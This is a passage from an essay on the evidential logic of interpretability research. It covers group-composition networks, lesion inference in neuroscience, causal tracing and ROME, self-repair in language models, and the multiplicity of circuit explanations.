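| Reverse signs on both sides | 100% (1.97 × 10⁻⁶) | 99.69% (0.066) |
| Reverse signs on the left only | 0% (22.39) | 0% (17.2) |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% (3.69 × 10⁻¹³) | 99.88% (0.0045) |
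| Noise with average +1 | 88% (0.029) | 49.80% (1.79) |
| Noise with average −1 | 98% (0.0021) | 83.17% (0.78) |

Every change had the same kind of effect in both groups of networks. Wu and colleagues had trained theirs for less time, which explains the higher loss before the changes. Exchanging the input weights is an especially poor test because even networks that add, where the order of the inputs doesn't affect the answer, learn different weights for the two inputs, and exchanging them ruins the result.

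These results would have been likely whether or not the S5 networks compared cosets, so they could not raise the odds of the coset account by much. They do support the more general claim that the neurons rely on left and right values that cancel. The networks that add probably share this property, and McCracken and colleagues later argued that such networks use approximate cosets. The null model therefore lacks exact cosets but may contain something similar. Failed predictions would have been much more informative. If reversing the signs on both sides had destroyed performance, for example, that would have been strong evidence against the coset account.

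None of this weakens the original observation about cosets. Wu and colleagues found neurons whose values were constant on cosets in all the networks they examined, including the 45 that did not fit their explanation.

### Weak criticism from failed proofs

A guarantee of 0% is also weak evidence against the coset account, because the account leaves a lot open. Many choices of values would cancel at the right moments, and many choices of output weights would favour the right candidates. To be valid, the proof had to assume the worst about all of these. The idealised networks still had positive margins, but the possible shortfall was far larger than those margins. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. They also had to formalise a rival team's informal description, and a different formalisation might have given a better guarantee.

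A failed proof can be weak evidence against an explanation. When they tried to guarantee a low loss instead of a high accuracy, they got no meaningful result, even though the explanation and the networks were the same. They blame the crude way they adapted a method designed for accuracy.

A mostly correct explanation should pass a well-designed intervention, but a vague or partly wrong one can easily pass too. A compact proof is a harder test, since a vague or partly wrong explanation is unlikely to yield a tight guarantee in a third of the time, and even a mostly correct one can easily fail to. The coset account passed the intervention but did not yield a guarantee, so neither result is much evidence for or against it. The ρ-set account yielded a tight guarantee in that time on about half of the networks, which is strong evidence that it describes those networks well.

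This test only works for tasks with a known right answer for every input and networks small enough for the bounds to stay tight. Stander and colleagues stressed that they had many such advantages, including access to every possible input and a century of mathematics about the task, and still found the work difficult.

### What remained unexplained

The ρ-set account failed on 45% of the networks trained on S5, 48% of those trained on S4 and 78% of those trained on A5, the even permutations of five items. Networks in which the direction *a* varied had larger weights and a higher loss, so Wu and colleagues think these networks got stuck at a poor solution during training. They also suggest, but did not test, that networks missing neurons for some pairs approximate the full sum, much as one can estimate an area from a limited number of slices. They took only a preliminary look at groups whose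 representations need complex numbers.

None of the three teams could explain why training leads each neuron to a single representation. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that from a random start, each neuron in a similar network almost surely settles on one irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, where that is different). Its weights also take the simple form that Wu and colleagues observed, in which the output weights follow from the product of the two sets of input weights.

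The proof applies to networks that see the entire multiplication table during training and that square their neurons' inputs instead of using ReLU. Squaring makes exact multiplication easy, as Chughtai and colleagues had pointed out, because *pq* = ((*p* + *q*)² − (*p* − *q*)²)/4. A theorem about such networks therefore can't show whether a ReLU network multiplies matrices, which was the original dispute. The main theorem also doesn't establish that the weights form ρ-sets, so the part of the third explanation that accounts for cosets is still based on observation.

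In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) proved that two-layer networks with extremely small initial weights learn one irreducible representation at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs are encoded. Chughtai and colleagues had found that the order varied between runs with the same encoding, so the theorem does not fully describe their networks.

Other recent work has applied the first explanation to new tasks. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends it to multiplication modulo composite numbers, where some elements have no inverse. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) studies infinite groups, and lists the study by Chughtai and colleagues among those that gave evidence that "the model learned the proposed algorithm". Given the two later studies of the S5 network, that overstates the evidence for S5. The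 evidence that the networks organise their weights by representation has held up well, but the only matrices anyone has shown them multiplying are the 1×1 matrices 1 and −1.

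## From damage to function in brains and in networks

Stander and colleagues became confident in their account of the permutation networks after they damaged the networks and saw what stopped working. Neurologists have argued from damage to function for two centuries, and their disputes over it apply to neural networks almost unchanged. In its shortest form, the argument is that damaging part X impairs task T, so X performs T. It needs at least four premises:

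1. The damage affected X and nothing else that matters for T.
2. The damage impaired T in particular and didn't just make everything harder.
3. The rest of the system went on working as it had before.
4. T, or some step in T, is a job that a single part does.

The first three premises show at most that the system normally depends on X, which doesn't establish X's function. The psychologist Richard Gregory illustrated this in 1961 with a radio. Removing a resistor may make the radio howl, but it doesn't follow that the resistor's function is to suppress howling.

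### Broca's patients

In 1861 Paul Broca, a surgeon in Paris, examined a man named Leborgne, who for many years had been able to say little except "tan", although he seemed to understand much of what people said to him. Leborgne died days later, and Broca found damage in his left frontal lobe. A second patient, Lelong, who could say only a few words, had damage in nearly the same place. Broca concluded that this region, now called Broca's area, was responsible for articulate speech.

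Broca preserved both brains without dissecting them. In 2007 Nina Dronkers and colleagues scanned them and found that the damage ran much deeper than the surface Broca had inspected, into fibres that connect the front and back of the brain. By then, other neurologists had found that people with damage confined to Broca's area usually regain fluent speech. The first premise was therefore false for the patients who made the argument famous.

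Examining more patients doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Stroke damage follows the layout of the blood vessels, so neighbouring regions tend to be damaged together, and a hundred patients can share the same misleading overlap.

### Losing a place or losing an amount

In the 1820s, Pierre Flourens rejected localization within the cerebral hemispheres. He cut slices from the brains of pigeons and other animals, and reported that perception, judgement and will faded together as he cut deeper and returned together if the animal recovered. But he assigned the coordination of movement to the cerebellum and breathing to the brainstem, so his disagreement with the localizers was about how finely the brain can be divided by function.

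A century later, Karl Lashley removed different amounts of cortex from different parts of rats' brains and tested the rats in mazes. In his 1929 book he reported that the number of errors a rat made in a difficult maze depended on how much cortex it had lost and hardly at all on which part. He concluded that the cortex works on such problems as a whole and that one area can substitute for another.

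Walter Hunter soon proposed a rival explanation. A rat can find its way by sight, touch, smell and the feel of its own movements, and a larger cut destroys more of these. The results would therefore look the same even if each area had its own function. Lashley's data barely favour either explanation, because a maze is too broad a task to separate them. The same problem can arise when researchers ablate parts of a language model and record only its overall accuracy.

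### Double dissociation

A patient who fails at task A but succeeds at task B may simply find A harder. Neuropsychologists test this explanation by looking for a second patient with the opposite pattern, a combination that Hans-Lukas Teuber named double dissociation in 1955. After brain surgery in 1953, the patient H.M. could no longer form lasting new memories of events but could still repeat a short list of digits. K.F., whom Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described in 1969, could reliably repeat only one or two digits but had normal long-term memory. If one task were merely harder, damage should always affect it first, so a difference in difficulty should not produce both patterns.

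So a double dissociation is strong evidence for the second premise. Many researchers went further and took it as evidence that the brain contains a separate module for each task. That inference requires double dissociations to be improbable in systems without such modules.

David Plaut showed in 1995 that double dissociations, in which damage in one place impairs one ability more and damage in another place impairs a second ability more, can occur in a network without a separate module for each ability. The network, from earlier work with Shallice, learned to pronounce 40 written words by way of their meanings. Half the words were concrete and half abstract, and the concrete ones had many more semantic features. One set of connections led from spelling to meaning. Another set, the clean-up connections, pulled a rough pattern of meaning towards the nearest known word. Damage to the first set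 impaired abstract words more. Severe damage to the clean-up connections impaired concrete words more, because their many features had made the network rely on clean-up for them. Patients show both patterns, but no part of the network was dedicated to either kind of word.

As defenders of double dissociation can point out, the damage did reveal two parts with different jobs. But those jobs were mapping spelling to meaning and cleaning up the result, which nobody would have guessed from the names of the impaired tasks. Plaut also found that the effects of lesions of the same size at the same site varied widely, depending on which connections they happened to remove. A neuropsychologist who publishes the most striking single patients could therefore be selecting for chance differences in damage.

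### Faces

People with prosopagnosia have trouble recognising faces, though some have little difficulty recognising objects. The patient C.K., whom Morris Moscovitch and colleagues described in 1997, had trouble recognising objects but not faces. In the same year, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues used brain imaging to find an area in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, that responded more to faces than to common objects in 12 of 15 people. They proposed that it was specialised for perceiving faces.

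James Haxby and colleagues challenged this in 2001. They recorded patterns of activity across a wide stretch of visual cortex while people looked at faces, houses, cats and several kinds of manufactured object. They could use these patterns to tell which category a person was viewing, even after excluding the places that responded most to that category. Weak responses outside the "face area" contained information about faces, and the face area's own responses also contained information about other things.

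The two findings conflict less than the two theories do. Haxby's analysis shows where an experimenter can read the category, but the brain may not use that information, just as a probe can read a property that a language model does not use. Kanwisher's shows where the response is strongest, but that area may also have other functions. An intervention is more informative. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues passed current through electrodes over the face areas of a patient's brain, and the patient reported that the faces of people in the room became distorted while other things did not. This is good evidence that those areas contribute something particular to seeing faces, though other areas may contribute too.

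### Reverse inference

Imaging also popularized a different inference, in which a researcher sees activity in a region during a task and concludes that the person is using the mental process associated with that region. In *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?* (2004), Poldrack and Wagner called this reverse inference and presented it as one way for imaging to inform psychology. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack worked out how much evidence it provides.

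By Bayes' theorem, the answer depends on how often the region is active when the process is absent as well as when it is present. Poldrack estimated this for Broca's area and language by counting comparisons in BrainMap, a database of published imaging studies.

| | Language tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Broca's area active | 166 | 199 |
| Broca's area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or 19%, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 8.5%, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.3. If the odds that a task involves language start out even, seeing the activity should raise the probability to 69%. If the starting probability is 27%, the share of language comparisons in the database, it should rise to only 45%. If the area had been active in 1% of the other comparisons, the ratio would have been 19, and even odds would have become a probability of 95%.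 Selectivity therefore matters more than how reliably the area responds. The figures also depend on which studies people published and how they classified the tasks.

In a companion paper, Henson (2006) recommended forward inference, which uses qualitatively different patterns of brain activity to decide between competing theories. Forward inference resembles Platt's method because both start with rival theories that predict different results.

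Interpretability researchers make a reverse inference whenever they see an active feature labelled "coffee" and conclude that the model is processing coffee. If nobody has measured how often the feature is active when coffee is absent, this conclusion can be wrong, as with the feature that also responded to "coffin".

### Decomposition and localization

The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described these practices as research strategies in their 1993 book *Discovering Complexity*. Decomposition breaks a system's behaviour into simpler operations and the system itself into parts. Localization assigns the operations to the parts. Both are heuristics that often help but can fail. Scientists revise the first breakdown as they learn more.

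In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza applies this account to neural networks and stresses that localization needs independent evidence that something in the system performs each operation. Otherwise a researcher may search for the location of an operation the system never performs. Rabiza also describes an optional later stage, recomposition, in which scientists build a working model from the parts they have identified. For example, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied neurons that detect curves in an image classifier. They traced how earlier neurons combine into curve detectors, then tried to implement the inferred algorithm by hand in a new network. This test is demanding because a description that omits an important step is unlikely to produce a working detector.

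Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the idea that a network has one correct decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. Williams and colleagues suggest judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This is sensible as long as a wrong decomposition would make the intervention fail, but some interventions on language models would work even if the decomposition were wrong.

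### A chip with a known mechanism

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on a system that people already understood, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and an Atari games console used a nearly identical one. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly. The "behaviours" they studied were starting up the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

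"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports removing transistors one at a time from a simulated chip and checking whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, and some of these stopped only one. A neuroscientist might conclude that the transistors that stopped only *Donkey Kong* are specialized for that game.

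The chip's transistors implement simple operations such as addition. When a lesion removes an operation that a game needs while starting up, the game fails. The example is useful because the first three premises of the lesion argument are true here. Each lesion removed exactly one transistor, some lesions impaired one game and spared the others, and the rest of the chip did not reorganise itself. The conclusion is still wrong because no transistor has the job of running *Donkey Kong*.

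Other methods also produced results that looked like findings about brains:

- Some transistors' activity varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of the five that Jonas and Kording displayed had anything directly to do with brightness.
- Average activity within regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation.
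- A statistical test for the flow of influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip holds results. In *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction.

One objection is that a chip is a poor model of a brain. Engineers designed the chip, its transistors are all one physical type, and it is deterministic. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and have far more inputs each, and mammals rarely suffer from losing a single one. Jonas and Kording grant most of these differences and compare the chip in scale and specialization to a small worm rather than a mouse. They add that several of them should make the chip easier to analyse.

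A sceptic could also object that neurologists study damage to regions, not to single neurons. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) describes a thought experiment in which a neuropsychologist has a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. Those with faulty displays all have damaged video cards. The neuropsychologist would be right to conclude that the video card handles the display, but this doesn't explain how the card works. Jonas and Kording likewise accept that removing the whole graphics chip might reveal a rough division of labour, but deny that this would amount to understanding.

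Another objection is that psychologists design tasks to isolate one process, while starting a game involves many. Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, but they reply that nobody can make a brain do only one thing. Their study shows that standard methods can produce specific, repeatable but false attributions, though it can't show how often this happens in brains.

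### Locating a fact

Language models resemble brains more than the chip does in some ways, because training shapes them and they usually survive the loss of a part. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where such a model stores a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that restores parts of a damaged run:

1. Give the model "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its activations as it predicts "Seattle".
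2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that it probably gets the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its original value and see how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the model's state at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6. When Meng and colleagues held the MLPs at that token in their noisy state, restoring the early layers no longer helped. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the last token of the subject's name.

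They then tested this by changing facts with the editing method ROME. It treats a weight matrix W in one MLP as a memory that turns a key k, representing the subject, into a value v, representing what the model knows about it. It finds a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer, then changes the matrix to

W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where C describes how keys usually vary and Λ is chosen so that the new matrix turns k into v\*. The edit disturbs other stored facts as little as possible. On a standard test, ROME made the model give the new answer 99.8% of the time.

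That figure is weak evidence about location, because ordinary training confined to a single layer succeeded 99.6% of the time. A better argument for ROME is that its edits carried over to rephrased sentences without affecting other subjects. On a harder test, the competing methods achieved only one of these two results.

### Tracing and editing come apart

If an edit works because it changes where the model stores a fact, it should work best where tracing finds that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this for 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that people usually edit. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero.

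| Used to predict ROME's success | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict and might make this an unfair test. But Hase and colleagues found the same result with other measures of success, such as how well the edit carried over to paraphrases. They also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all of these, adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2% of the variance, and that was in an artificial task that copied causal tracing by adding noise to the subject's name.

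Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers *could* store a fact and that some happen to do so. If so, an edit in one layer can override what the model has accumulated in others. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact, citing evidence that swapping layers changes a model's behaviour very little. Hase and colleagues find the idea surprising, citing evidence that swapping layers can do serious damage.

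Their other reading is that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows which activations carry the fact during a run, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. This reading is more convincing, and Makelov and colleagues' finding that ROME edits rely on a direction's disconnected part also supports it. On this reading, the tracing results still hold, but they lose the support that Meng and colleagues hoped to get from editing. Hase and colleagues also say that tracing identifies the right token, since ROME works better at the end of the subject's name than elsewhere.

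Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found an even clearer failure in work on truthfulness. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B and made the model more truthful by adding a vector to those heads' outputs. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this worked much better than doing the same to 16 random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Because the random heads provide a proper null model, this result looks like excellent evidence for localization.

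But the probes and the added vectors came from the same activations, so the method may have produced poor vectors for any head where the probe did badly. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the random heads did about as well as the selected ones, and both did about as well as an edit trained on all the heads. Of 24 randomly chosen single heads, five were enough on their own, and none of the five had stood out in the probe results. The selected heads kept a slight advantage only on multiple-choice questions. The study covers one model and one behaviour, but it shows that a null model can fail when the intervention is biased towards the hypothesis.

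Recent work fits the view that tracing is more useful for finding broad regions than single layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and direct tests of editing both pointed to early-to-middle MLPs at the end of the subject's name. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location in layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on how the sentence was worded. It gives only a few examples, but a fact's storage site shouldn't change with the wording. Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) uses it to select six adjacent layers in each model, with a peak at layer 4 for Llama-3.1-8B.

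### When other parts compensate

The third premise, that everything else goes on as before, had already failed for the name movers in GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let all later layers respond.

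The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation should also disrupt later layers. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

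McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model they had trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for it, although Wang and colleagues had suggested it might be. Dropout could still have encouraged the backup heads in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training sometimes breaks components by accident and so favors networks that tolerate the damage, but they did not test this.

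The MLPs' response suggests a less dramatic explanation. Suppose a head adds 3 to a logit and a later MLP always subtracts a third of what the head added. Removing the head then lowers the logit by 2, not 3. The difference looks like repair, although the MLP's rule is the same before and after the head is removed.

Even the arithmetic between layers can look like repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it costs only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Some of this came from LayerNorm, which divides a model's running total by a measure of its size, S. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number,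 S′, and everything that remains grows:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

With an original logit of 15 and a ratio of 1.02, removing a contribution of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.3 − 0.51, or −0.21. More than half of the expected loss of 0.5 has disappeared without any component taking over. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair of direct effects to LayerNorm. The rest varied widely between heads and between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original effect, so they doubted it had a single explanation.

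Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of deleting these neurons' signal, they changed it by degrees. At λ = 1 it had its normal value, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguished true from false, and at λ = −1 it had the value for the opposite answer. A backup that waits for a failure should do nothing at first and then switch on. But the contribution of most later components changed along a straight line:

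E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 components. It was negative for 52 of these, so they opposed the main neurons' signal and opposed it less as it weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call such components counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the results at two values in between, with R² from 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In the indirect object circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

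This is good evidence against a sudden switch in the tested components. It is weaker evidence for a universal rule, because the components were chosen for outputs that favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, and the relationship stops being linear beyond λ = −1. But the rule can also explain components that seem idle. If own is 2 and γ is −2, the component contributes 0 in the normal model and 2 when the signal is gone, without switching on.

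Researchers who ablate one component at a time will miss backup components. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three name movers, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead began by removing three other heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed first. Researchers need to know which heads those are before they can use the method.

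Components may often oppose each other even in undamaged networks. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly cancels the previous layer's output. This tendency appeared during training, and their interventions showed that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of that output. Ablating a layer would then also remove the next layer's correction, which could look like repair. This can't fully explain repair, because they found no such pattern in GPT-2, where the backup heads were first discovered.

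### A patient that can be copied

Neurologists and interpretability researchers need the same four premises, but interpretability researchers can check them much more thoroughly. They can run the intact and damaged networks on the same sentence, undo the damage, and repeat the test with half as much damage. A neurologist usually first sees a patient after the damage, with no record of the brain beforehand and no second copy to compare it with.

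The first premise is therefore much easier to satisfy in a network, as long as the replacement values don't cause damage of their own. Researchers can check the second premise on thousands of tasks. The third often fails in both systems, but for different reasons. A brain may recover over weeks or months as its connections change, whereas a network's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so it compensates within a single run, without learning. Evidence about one kind of compensation therefore doesn't transfer to the other. It also means that a researcher can measure a network's response directly instead of waiting for it to settle.

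Better access helps least with the fourth premise. Jonas and Kording had complete access to their chip and could still have wrongly concluded that a transistor was specific to one game. Engineers choose a language model's layers and attention heads before training, and the model's operations may not follow those boundaries.

Damaging a thousand copies of one network is like examining the same patient a thousand times. The measurement becomes very precise, but researchers have to train other networks and repeat the experiment on them to learn whether a function usually sits in the same place.

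## When the evidence fits several explanations equally well

Repeating an experiment on newly trained networks can't show which of two incompatible explanations is right if both predict the same result every time. This problem is called underdetermination.

Underdetermination can be temporary. The clock and pizza algorithms fit the evidence equally well until Zhong and colleagues measured two quantities on which the algorithms differ. In other cases, no amount of further data of the same kind would show which explanation is right.

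Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if different values of it always lead to different distributions of data. Suppose that a measurement equals *a* + *b* plus some noise, and we want to know *a*. From a million measurements, we might learn that the sum is 10, but *a* = 3 with *b* = 7 predicts exactly the same data as *a* = 6 with *b* = 4, so *a* is not identifiable. Assuming that *b* is zero would give us a unique answer, even if the assumption were false. We could instead find a new measurement that depends on *a* alone.

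*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends similar remedies for two problems in interpreting neural networks. Probes and sparse autoencoders face underspecification, because many predictive models fit the same activations. Restricting the permitted explanations reduces this problem. Ablation and circuit discovery face overdetermination, because a network may contain several pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour. For overdetermination, the paper recommends testing the network further, usually with more targeted interventions.

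### Rivals, notations and levels of detail

Two explanations are rivals only if they can't both be true. Two explanations of a logic circuit differ only in notation if one writes "true" as 1 and the other writes it as 0. The clock algorithm and the approximate cosets described by McCracken and colleagues explain modular addition at different levels of detail, so both could be true of the same network.

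*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. But a difference in place isn't enough to make two explanations incompatible. A network can compute a value in one layer and pass it on to the next, so two researchers who find it in different layers are both right. Their explanations conflict only if each researcher claims to have found the only place.

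It can also be hard to tell whether two theories are rivals. The paper's example from physics is classical mechanics, which has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation. The Lagrangian formulation describes a system by positions and velocities, and the Hamiltonian by positions and momenta, but they make identical predictions. The paper treats them as incompatible theories about what exists. But in ordinary cases a mathematical transformation turns each into the other, so one can also regard them as a single theory in two notations.

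### Two ways to compute XOR

The function XOR takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm computes OR (whether at least one input is 1) and AND (whether both are), then outputs 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0. Another checks whether only *a* is 1 and whether only *b* is 1, then outputs 1 if either check succeeds.

| *a*, *b* | OR | AND | Only *a* | Only *b* | Output |
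|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms differ in more than notation, because neither one's pair of intermediate values can be computed from the other's. The first algorithm's values are the same for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the second's are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

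The outputs are identical, so researchers have to look inside the network. Those who start from a candidate algorithm usually score it by interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

1. Choose a variable in the algorithm and the neurons that supposedly hold it.
2. Run the algorithm on one input, but give the variable the value it has for a second input.
3. Run the network on the first input, but overwrite the chosen neurons with their activations for the second input.
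4. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The IIA is the share of pairs for which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

XOR is 0 for both 1, 1 and 0, 0. If the first algorithm runs on 1, 1 but AND is given its value for 0, 0, then OR is 1 and AND is 0, so the output becomes 1. In the second algorithm, both variables are 0 for both inputs, so replacing either one changes nothing.

The two explanations assign their variables to different neurons. A researcher therefore overwrites one set of neurons to test the first algorithm and another set to test the second, and both can pass. If the explanations assigned their variables to the same neurons, this experiment would refute at least one of them.

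### Counting the explanations

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows that this happens in practice. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR. The researchers ran every possible circuit in it with the rest of the network removed, then looked for ways to interpret the neurons of each successful circuit as logic gates. They also worked in the opposite direction, taking two of the 56 formulas for XOR that could fit into a network of this depth and searching for neurons that matched the variables.

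| Question | Result for the XOR network |
|---|---|
| Is there only one circuit? | No, 85 circuits get every answer right |
| Does a circuit have only one interpretation? | No, it has 535.8 on average |
| Does only one algorithm match the network? | No, both of those tested reach an IIA of 1 |
| Does an algorithm match in only one place? | No, the two algorithms have 159 perfect mappings between them |

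The circuits have 45,543 interpretations in total. This overstates the number of different ideas, because two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one harmless connection. But the search left out interpretations that spread one gate over several neurons, and it tried only two algorithms. Running a circuit alone shows only that it could do the task, which is weak evidence of how the whole network does it. The perfect IIA scores are more troubling because they come from interventions on the complete network.

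Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four gates. This gives some reason to hope that a language model, which has to use the same components for many tasks, has fewer competing explanations than its size suggests. But when the researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

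### Mappings that fit anything

An IIA score also depends on which mappings a researcher allows. Distributed alignment search usually allows only linear ones, which rotate the activations and assign some of the resulting directions to each variable. The theory behind the method, causal abstraction, doesn't require this. It counts an algorithm as a description of a network if some mapping makes interventions on the two correspond. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the mapping, any algorithm for a task matches any network that does the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

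- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption, if one ignores rounding. This assumption explains why the theorem holds. If a layer's activations still identify the input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can look up that input and determine the value of each of the algorithm's variables. After an intervention, it can produce activations that make the network give the output the algorithm requires. The mapping then performs the computation that the explanation attributes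 to the network.

To see whether such mappings can be learned, Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as mappings for Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification, and the algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. The mappings reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. For the largest model, an eight-layer mapping had a nearly perfect IIA throughout the model's training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The IIA of linear mappings followed the model's performance much more closely.

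A perfect score from an unrestricted mapping is therefore hardly any evidence that a network uses the algorithm. But the theorem shows only that a suitable mapping exists, not that a mapping learned from some inputs will work on others. When Sutter and colleagues tested the mappings on names absent from the training data, the IIA was low. In another task, the IIA for one of three algorithms stayed at about 50% even with the more powerful mappings, probably because they still weren't powerful enough. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out getting better evidence from restricted mappings or from tests on genuinely new inputs.

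### One language model, thousands of analyses

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can check whether reasonable analysts would reach the same conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) does this for GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The motivation was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. A document based on a circuit is of little use if a second analyst would have written an incompatible one.

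Mahale varied seven choices: the discovery method, the type of ablation, the source of the replacement activations, the performance measure, the threshold that determines a circuit's size, the prompt format and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale registered the plan before running the main analysis.

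Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 gave a claim. For the others, no circuit met the threshold.

| Comparison | Pairs of settings that disagree |
|---|---|
| All claims | 73.2% |
| Same measure of performance | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size, with size left out of the claim | 27.1% |
| Random circuits, compared in the same way as the row above | 38.2% |

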